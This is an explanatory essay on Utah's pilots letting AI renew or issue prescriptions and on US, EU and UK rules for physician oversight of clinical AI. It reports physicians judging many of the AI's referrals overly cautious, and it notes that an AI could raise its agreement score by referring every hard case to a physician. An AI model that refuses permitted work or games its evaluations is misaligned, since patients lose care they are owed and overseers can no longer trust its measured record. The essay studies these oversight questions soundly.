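Suppose the man with the sore calf reached hospital in time and now takes apixaban, a blood thinner that treats clots and helps prevent new ones. Apixaban is on Doctronic's list. When his prescription runs out, a careless renewal could leave him taking it with a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely, while a needless refusal could leave him unprotected against another clot.

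### What Doctronic's AI may do

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. The office can relax specific state rules for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rules should change. Utah's licensing division agreed not to penalize Doctronic for letting an AI authorize renewals, as long as the company follows the terms. Other laws still apply, including federal law on medical devices.

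The patient proves his identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic's software checks this against Surescripts, a record of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The AI then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient pays $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

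The AI can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is too complex, or the medicine may be causing harm. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point, and the patient must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The signed list has 192 entries, from vitamin E to heart drugs. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's mistakes, or set aside its own money to pay for them.

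### Three phases of review

Physicians employed by Doctronic do the reviewing, in three phases:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI sends renewals directly, and a physician reviews every one soon afterwards. This lasts for 1,000 patients.
3. Physicians review a random 5–10% of renewals each month.

Under the signed agreement, the first phase covered only the first 250 patients. The list has about 190 drugs, so that averages little more than one patient per drug. Physicians might never have checked an apixaban renewal before the AI began sending them on its own. The state has since raised the requirement to 250 renewals for each group of medicines, and the office must still approve the move to the second phase. If the groups match the nine classes in the signed list, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The class of blood thinners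 and similar drugs has only five drugs, so each would get about 50 reviews on average.

Dinsmore describes a jump from full review straight to a sample of about 10%, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for the second phase. The signed agreement is stricter and requires full review in that phase. This matters because it is the only phase in which physicians check everything the AI does on its own.

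The second phase saves time for the patient but not for the physician, who still reads every case. Only the third phase relieves her of most of the work.

Physician review after the fact is much safer for prescription renewals than for triage, where a correction the next day may come too late. If the AI wrongly renews a 90-day supply of a blood pressure pill, a physician who notices the next day can phone the patient before they have taken more than one or two. Renewals are therefore a sensible place to start, although some mistakes, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone who is already bleeding, must be corrected sooner.

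### The first results

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and sent the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab tests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

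The table applies these percentages to 1,000 imaginary requests.

| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician was satisfied | 22 |
| Passed the case to a physician | This was appropriate | 193 |
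| Passed the case to a physician | This was overly cautious | 87 |

Without review, about 3% of the renewals the AI recommended would have gone to patients about whom two physicians had doubts. Probably fewer would have caused harm, because the missing information was often something like a confirming lab result, and most of those results would presumably have been normal.

But the 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician looked only at cases where the first had objected, so this second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A second physician who also checked the 655 undisputed renewals would probably have questioned some of them.

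The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked the man whether he had started taking ibuprofen for his knee, both he and the physician might overlook it, and the case would count as agreement.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its Medical Licensing Board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published figures can't establish this. When the first physician objected to the AI's recommendation, the second sided with her only about a third of the time, but those were contested cases, where we would expect physicians to disagree most. A fair comparison needs two physicians to judge the same random sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's answers. Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process* page now tells companies to publish such a comparison every quarter,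 using a measured rate of disagreement between humans.

Doctronic also used a published scale to grade how risky each disagreement was. The grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page updated about three months after the launch. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit to trick the system, but the office thinks the safeguards protect ordinary users.

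These results are encouraging for a new service, but the company's own physicians did the reviewing, and the company has an interest in moving to the next phase. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small. The office has begun an independent review, whose findings should be more reliable than the company's figures.

There is even less evidence of benefit. On its status page, the office mentions anecdotes about convenience, service in several languages and more thorough medical histories, but says it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

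When Fierce Healthcare covered the May results, the pilot was still in its first phase, and a practitioner authorized every request. Its original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The office can extend a pilot up to twice, by a year each time, but must decide on each extension separately.

### What 250 good renewals can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible rate is conventionally the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. It is roughly 3/*n*, or 1.2% for 250 renewals.

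| Renewals reviewed with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

So a perfect record over 250 renewals is still compatible with a serious error rate of 1.2%, or about one in every 84. The true rate may well be far lower. A rate of 1.2% would be tolerable if the worst outcome were a rash, but alarming for blood thinners.

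This calculation assumes that the physicians notice every error. In the experiment with planted errors in patient messages, physicians caught about a third. If Doctronic's reviewers did no better, a clean record over 250 renewals would be compatible with an error rate of about 3.6%. Errors in renewals may be easier to spot, because the physician can follow a fixed checklist, but nobody has published a catch rate for this pilot. Doctronic could measure it by planting errors during the first phase.

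Checking a random sample of renewals can also miss rare faults. Suppose the AI has a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 renewals, such as failing to recognize one brand name of a drug that interacts with apixaban. A random sample of 100 renewals has only a 9.5% chance of including an affected one, so it would probably miss the fault, just as Boston's hundred chats could have missed a rare harm. A fault that affects 5% of renewals would almost certainly show up in a sample of that size.

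If the service handles 2,000 renewals a month and physicians sample 5%, they will review 100 of them. The fault will affect about two patients a month, and on average 20 patients will get a faulty renewal before one is sampled. That average depends on the share sampled, not on the number of renewals. If physicians sample 10%, it falls to 10 patients. If they notice only a third of the faults they see, the averages rise to 60 patients at 5% sampling and 30 at 10%.

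Random samples are therefore good for checking whether a service has become much worse, but they are poor for finding rare dangers. Doctronic doesn't rely on them alone. Pharmacists can question any renewal, physicians analyze the cases that the AI passed on, and another AI reads every conversation. These checks could find some rare faults sooner, if they don't share the first AI's mistakes.

Physicians could also review every renewal of the riskiest drugs and very few renewals of vitamin D. Suppose 60 of a month's 2,000 renewals are for blood thinners, and physicians have time to review 100. A random sample would include only about three of the blood thinner renewals, but physicians who prioritized by risk could review all 60 and still have time for 40 others.

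Another difficulty is that the software changes. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians had judged 31% of its referrals overly cautious. That would help patients who waited unnecessarily. But if the AI approved all of those requests, it would recommend renewal for about 81% of requests instead of 72%, and roughly one renewal in nine would be of a kind that the tested version had referred to a physician. Physicians would have to review those cases in advance again for the AI's record to mean much. The same applies when the company replaces the underlying model, even with a better one.

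### The Medical Licensing Board objects

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that each renewal requires a new decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. They said patients who keep renewing without such a decision may spend years on a poor treatment.

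The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before the launch. It also criticizes the 11 members who signed for acting outside a public meeting.

The reply is a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, since patients in the first phase were getting at least as much review as in an ordinary renewal. It is a weaker answer to the Board's main argument, which applies to the later phases, when the AI would decide on a renewal before any physician saw it. The American College of Physicians made this distinction in its letter to the Board's chair, acknowledging that physicians were reviewing renewals for now but objecting to any plan for an AI to approve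 them without a physician's review at the time.

The Board's complaint about being left out seems to have had some effect. The office has since set up a working group with the Board and now takes new proposals to it.

### How much does a physician know when she renews a prescription?

The strongest practical objection to the pilot is that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but doesn't reliably show his blood tests, his new diagnoses, or a specialist's note that he should stop a drug. For the man on apixaban, it would show that he collects his pills every month, but not that his kidneys are failing.

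The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) considers three options: requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's records or offer a free video appointment before any renewal, encouraging this but letting patients decline, or leaving the rules unchanged. It recommends the second option, with Doctronic recording why patients decline.

Its main argument is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A covering physician may clear a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. In an emergency, Utah pharmacists can already supply up to 30 days of many medicines, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people who most need the service, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have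 no primary care provider.

This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal physician. But the office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember him. Past records are also most useful in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's patients want to renew.

The office is less convincing when it argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. Its own examples of useful records include kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins, thyroid tests, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes a common type of antidepressant. Yet the signed list includes metformin, several statins, thyroid hormone and several of those antidepressants.

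The office did propose stricter rules for some drugs. Before renewing apixaban, the AI would have to ask about bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations, and pass the case to a physician if any answer was yes. The first renewal would last only 30 days. The patient would see a physician and have his kidneys checked after about 90 days, then see a physician twice a year. If Doctronic follows these rules, the man's use of apixaban will be reviewed more regularly than it might be in a busy clinic.

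The case for taking some risk is that people who run out of medicine also come to harm. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that not taking medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. But he counted being unable to afford the medicine among those difficulties, and a $4 renewal doesn't lower the medicine's price. Many people also stop taking medicines they already have at home. The pilot could save lives, but the national death toll is little help in estimating how many.

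Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an AI after approval without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The state now lists her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Health Affairs* that AI tools working like clinicians need something like a medical license, with common standards for when they are ready to practice.

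Utah's phases resemble medical training, in which a supervisor checks everything a new doctor does and gradually steps back. But a new doctor who has handled 250 patients well has usually shown good judgment that carries over to other kinds of patients. An AI's record may be a weaker guide to how it will handle unfamiliar cases, and a software update can suddenly change its behavior. On the other hand, the AI applies the same rules at any hour, and test results for one copy apply to every copy.

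### Psychiatric renewals with Legion Health

In spring 2026, Utah signed a second agreement, this time with Legion Health, whose AI renews established psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants (TechRepublic, *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, 2026). According to the Utah Department of Commerce, up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

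The AI can't renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or any controlled substance. It must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The handoff works only if the AI notices the problem, and a patient afraid of losing his medicine may hide it. A physician who reads the transcript afterwards relies on the same answers, so more review would help less here than a conversation with someone who knows the patient.

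Legion's agreement sets two pass marks. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Doctronic's signed agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI among its measures but sets no pass mark.

Doctronic's first results would have failed Legion's standard, with 91% agreement from the first physician and 97% after the second. This comparison is rough because the two companies may count disagreements differently. A pass mark therefore means little unless the state also specifies how to count disagreements.

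High pass marks can also tempt a company to make agreement easier. Physicians who work for it may hesitate to record the fifth disagreement. That would make the evidence unreliable, which is a good reason to have outsiders do some of the reviewing. The AI can also improve its score by referring every difficult case to a physician, but this is harmless apart from the physician time it uses.

### First prescriptions for acne

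In October 2026 Utah added pilots for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI runs the refill pilot. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, also signed agreements to test AI tools and report back.

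The acne pilot goes furthest, because the AI diagnoses the patient and chooses a new medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company, Nolla Health, charges from $4.99 a month. Its AI may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

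*AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) describes Utah as the first state to let an AI prescribe without a doctor, although in the first stage patients skip only the visit, and two Utah physicians must independently approve each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. That is more review than Doctronic's renewals get, even though the medicines prescribed here are mostly less dangerous than a blood thinner.

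| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews some psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses acne and prescribes skin treatments |
| Approval in advance | One physician, for 250 renewals per group of drugs | One physician, for 250 requests | Two physicians, for every prescription in the first stage |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the signed agreement | More than 98% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |
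| Review soon afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term review | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month |

Nolla's lower pass mark is reasonable because physicians can sensibly differ over which acne cream to try first, and a patient whose skin gets irritated can stop using it. The ban on missed hard stops is rightly stricter, because 249 good decisions about other patients don't make up for prescribing tretinoin to a pregnant woman.

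In the acne pilot, Nolla must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription in advance. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic step, although the office can change or end the pilot. An automatic return to full review is valuable because it doesn't require a company or an official to admit that relaxing review was a mistake. It would be more useful if it also applied after each major software update, before anyone had been hurt.

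A service can return to full review only if it has enough physicians available. If it has grown to 2,000 renewals a month while physicians review 5% of them, full review would immediately raise their workload from 100 renewals a month to 2,000. Without enough physicians, the service must make patients wait or stop taking requests, and a patient who is about to run out of apixaban can't safely go without it for long.

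## What do laws and regulators count as physician oversight?

Doctronic's contract with Utah specifies when the company may reduce physician review. Most medical AI has no such contract, and its legal status in the United States depends mainly on who receives the output and much less on how carefully anyone checks it.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, and the states decide who may practice medicine. A chatbot that diagnoses patients resembles both a device and a doctor, so both federal and state rules can apply. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July.

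### Advice that a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, which exempts it from the FDA's device requirements. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
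- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A product that sends a list of possible diagnoses for the man with the sore calf only to his physician may qualify for the exemption. A product that runs on the same model but sends the same list to him can't qualify, however accurate it is, because under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

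The exemption assumes that a professional can judge a recommendation for herself. Its fourth condition requires the software to make this possible, but doesn't require her to do it. The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users, the information the software needs, how it works and how it performed in clinical studies, and that the output point out missing data. Developers don't have to show that physicians who read this information catch the software's mistakes. In the CORA experiment, physicians were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they thought a citation supported it, so a product could cite its sources, qualify for the exemption and still mislead its users.

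It is unclear what counts as the "basis" of an LLM's recommendation. The model can write sensible reasons for a diagnosis, but those reasons may not be what produced the diagnosis. A physician can check whether they are medically sound, which is probably what matters most to the patient.

A product can also lose its exemption if it is meant for urgent decisions. The FDA thinks a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can therefore avoid FDA oversight, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. A tool built to triage breathless patients in an emergency department would probably be regulated as a device even if only physicians saw its output. A general diagnostic tool for clinics might be exempt, even though a clinic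 patient may also have an urgent condition, such as a blood clot.

The condition on images could affect newer chatbots. Under the guidance, an image taken for another purpose becomes a medical image when software analyzes it for a medical purpose. A version of AMIE that analyzes video of a patient's arm for signs of weakness would probably fail this condition, whether its conclusions went to the patient or a physician.

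In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives the user a single answer instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance treated such software as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The agency now does not intend to enforce its requirements when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises device makers, notes that the FDA did not define that phrase or change its reading of the statute. The FDA could therefore still decide to enforce its requirements for these products, because Congress has not exempted them.

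A physician given a list has to choose from it, but she can accept a single answer without thinking. Padding the list with unlikely diagnoses to satisfy a regulator would waste her time, so the change seems reasonable for cases with one plausible answer. However, the software determines which cases those are. If it assigns a very high probability to the man having a chest infection, it would present that diagnosis as the only appropriate option.

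### General information and medical advice

Some patient-facing software that meets the definition of a device doesn't need the FDA's permission. The January guidance leaves in place an older policy on mobile apps. Under that policy, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements for apps that turn a checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional. The agency wrote the policy with simpler software in mind than an LLM that can interview a patient and weigh the answers.

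Companies that sell consumer chatbots also rely on intended use. Federal law defines a device by what its maker intends it for, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the maker's claims are important evidence of that intention. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Similarly, MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personalized wellness recommendations and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

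But if the man describes his breathlessness and ChatGPT replies that he probably has a chest infection, he has received individualized medical advice, with or without a disclaimer. Guardrailed AMIE checks the content of each message, which is closer to what matters for patients, but even people don't always agree on what counts as advice.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, summarized in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the discussion paper, the FDA judges risk by how independently the software acts or directs someone to act, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. The agency says a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. It also asks whether patient-facing tools are riskier because patients are less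 able to judge an answer, and notes that tools for escalating care can be unsafe if they escalate too much or too little.

Evidence from Oxford and from the ChatGPT Health tests supports these concerns. But FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The FDA paper also states that it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to adopt the approaches it discusses.

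*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies had filed hundreds of comments by early November. Provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Formal rules could take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later, according to Covington.

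Meanwhile, the FDA is allowing some patient-facing AI. Its TEMPO pilot lets participants sell their products without prior authorization while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

The agency has also not acted against Utah's prescription pilots. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. A state can waive only its own rules, so Doctronic depends on the FDA's restraint, which is less secure than an authorization.

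### California's disclaimer and the reward for review

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

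Under this law, a California clinic can therefore let AI answer patients directly if it labels the answers. The labels are useful to patients. If the message the man received about a chest infection had included a warning and a phone number, he might have called and mentioned his leg.

But the exemption gives the clinic a reason to have someone review the message quickly. Once a provider has read it, the clinic can omit both the disclaimer and the instructions. The law doesn't specify how long the provider must spend on it, what information she needs or how many other messages she may have waiting. A draft with errors that physicians missed in Biro and colleagues' experiment could have gone to a California patient without any mention of AI. The patient would probably trust it more than a labeled message, and would have less reason to ask a question.

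The exemption has a sensible purpose. Without it, a clinic that paid physicians to review messages would have to use the same label as one that didn't, and patients might ignore a disclaimer that appeared on everything. A better rule would still reward physician review but require a more precise label, such as "AI drafted this message and Dr. Lee approved it," and keep the phone number whether or not a physician reviewed the message. This would also fit Pew's finding that US adults strongly want disclosure.

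The law also covers only healthcare providers. Someone who asks ChatGPT at home gets no protection from it.

Nevada is much stricter about mental health. A 2025 law forbids AI systems from providing mental or behavioral healthcare, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. Human providers may use AI only for administrative work, and they must independently review its output. A clinician's approval therefore can't make AI therapy legal in Nevada.

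### Utah's draft law

On November 24, 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", which it wrote with state representative Dave Shallenberger. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), from physician Azra Bihorac's publication Nonalgorithmic, describes the draft's terms. The draft is meant for the legislature's 2027 session but has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone".

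It sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- An **assistive** system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
- A **directive** system carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, following an approved written protocol.
- An **integrated autonomous** system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Doctronic's. A device that follows an approved algorithm to tell a patient to change the dose of his blood pressure medication would probably be directive.

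For review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches him, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that don't count:

1. checking a sample of the outputs
2. checking an output after it has reached the patient
3. confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
4. letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
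5. review by a clinician who is too overloaded, too rushed or too poorly informed to judge each output properly

The table applies this definition to the six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Meaningful review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises the physician only | Yes, if she can judge the advice | She decides before the patient hears anything |
| AI interviews, physician approves the advice | Yes, if she has enough time and information | The advice waits for her decision |
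| AI talks under live supervision | Probably not | Each message goes out unless she stops it |
| AI names diagnoses before a visit | No | The patient has already read them |
| AI acts, clinicians check a sample | No | Most patients get no review |
| AI answers alone | No | No clinician is involved |

The fifth exclusion is the most important improvement on California's rule. If a physician clears each message in ten seconds with forty more waiting, her approval wouldn't count. The AI would then be diagnosing without meaningful review, so a hospital could move its software into the autonomous class, which requires an agreement with the state, just by giving reviewers too much work.

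This definition will be hard to enforce. A hospital's records can show how long a physician had a message open, but not whether she was thinking about it, and some messages need only ten seconds. The definition also covers the conditions of the review but not its results, and the Pakistani trial suggests that even physicians with plenty of time can miss errors. To find out whether review worked, a state would also have to require something like planted test errors.

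The definition is probably too strict about live supervision. A physician who watches one conversation and can interrupt within seconds may protect a patient better than one who approves 40 drafts an hour. But live supervision is mostly useful in trials, where signing an agreement with the state is a reasonable burden.

Emergency instructions are a more serious problem. The safest chatbot for the man with the clot would tell him to call an ambulance without waiting for a physician. If that instruction counts as a clinical action, the chatbot might be classified as a directive system, and a clinic could remove the instruction to avoid needing an agreement. An explicit exception for emergency instructions would solve this.

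The draft would also make hospitals keep written answers to six questions about every AI tool:

- Which version is running?
- Which class does it belong to?
- Which patients is it for?
- Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it?
- Who hears about failures?
- Who is legally answerable?

Nobody could require a clinician to use AI as a condition of a license, a job or payment. The state would enforce these rules through the hospital's license. Hospitals would also have to find out how a tool was built and how it performs before deploying it. That may get harder. Nonalgorithmic reports that from December 28, 2026, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose this information for predictive tools.

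### Who would be liable under the draft

The Utah office says on its *Policy Work* page that it aims to place responsibility on whoever made the real decision. Under the draft, a clinician wouldn't fall short of the standard of care merely because she used AI or chose not to.

When she follows advice from an AI and it later proves mistaken, a court would presume she met that standard, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, who could still be liable for how they selected, configured, deployed or monitored the system.

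Suppose a physician approves the message about the chest infection and the man is harmed. The presumption probably wouldn't apply if the transcript in front of her mentioned his calf. It probably would if the AI never asked about his leg, and his lawyer would then have to argue that a reasonable physician would have noticed that the AI hadn't asked.

This seems fair to the physician, but it may make her legally safer with a tool that shows only a conclusion. A tool that also shows its evidence and uncertainty gives her more chances to catch an error, but also more ways to lose the presumption. The hospital's liability for choosing the tool is a reason to prefer one that shows more, as is the rule that review doesn't count when the clinician has too little information.

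The rules are tougher for systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. The draft treats anyone who controls such a system as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone with the formal or practical ability to deploy, configure, direct, limit or switch off the system. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic notes that a hospital that configures the system could also be a controller. No agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability.

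A company that removes the physician would therefore take on a physician's legal exposure. This is a good incentive, because the company would have to weigh the salaries it saves against the harm it might have to pay for. A lot of money would also depend on whether a clinician's review counted as "meaningful". After a serious error, a developer would want to show that a clinician had properly reviewed the output, while the clinician might want to show that she didn't have time to.

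### Licensing a company or authorizing a function

Utah's draft keeps autonomous AI inside temporary agreements. Two other proposals from autumn 2026 describe how it could get lasting permission.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies as a new type of healthcare provider. Its model bill, the AI Clinical Services Act, would let a fully autonomous AI diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe without a human supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1, from September. A company would first get a provisional license for two years, then a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

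In *The AI Clinical Services Act*, the Cicero Institute presents licensing as a safe alternative to bans and argues that licensed AI can relieve provider shortages and lower costs. The August version, *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), also distinguishes informational from autonomous roles and preventive from critical conditions. Comparing AI with a prudent human is sensible, since we don't demand a perfect record of physicians.

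The bill is weaker on how a company gets and keeps its license. If the state doesn't decide within 90 days, the company automatically receives a provisional license on its own sworn statement. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after five months, so 90 days is very little time to judge an AI that diagnoses and treats. Two thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor would have to approve any rule that materially restricts what a licensed AI may do, and no other licensing board could restrict reliance on these services. The bill would also cap the damages that companies in its trial program owe for harms such as pain and suffering. The physician each company names as medical director would not automatically be professionally liable for the AI's outputs.

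The bill limits regulators on the stated grounds that they might protect the incomes of human professionals. That risk is real, but the bill protects the interests of AI companies in much the same way.

The American Medical Association (AMA) published its own framework on October 13. It would authorize an AI system for a defined clinical function, on the principle that authorization should depend on evidence and continued good performance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA also uses the word "licensure" but explains in a footnote that it means permission to operate in a defined capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

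Under the AMA's approach, Doctronic's AI could renew listed drugs but would need new evidence before it could diagnose a breathless patient. This fits the evidence better, because good results on one task are a poor guide to performance on another. However, the approach could be slow, and developers may apply only for profitable functions if each one needs its own evidence. Physicians also have a financial interest in keeping the list short. But these problems don't justify licensing an AI by default.

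The FDA's discussion paper also borrows from how doctors are assessed. Arnold & Porter describe a "competency-based" evaluation, in which a device would first pass tests of its knowledge, safety and communication, and then be evaluated on clinical evidence. In some cases, that evidence could come from running the AI alongside real care without letting it affect patients. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, because states license doctors.

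Whether insurers pay for medical AI may matter as much as whether the law permits it. On October 29, Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate health committee, released a discussion draft called the PATIENT AI Act. It would have Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people 65 and over, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own, Nonalgorithmic reports. Utah's draft would allow this kind of AI only under a temporary agreement. A Medicare test could produce the independent evidence now missing if it measured patients' health, but it would also give companies a reason to remove physicians from services where they still help.

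### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law regulates software as a medical device if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, whether a clinician or a patient reads the output. Such software normally needs approval from an outside body.

The EU AI Act classes such software as high-risk and adds a duty of human oversight. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike Utah's definition, the duty doesn't require someone to approve each output in advance, so live supervision could satisfy it.

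As passed in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028. Under either timetable, the duties do not yet bind a hospital using such a device in December 2026.

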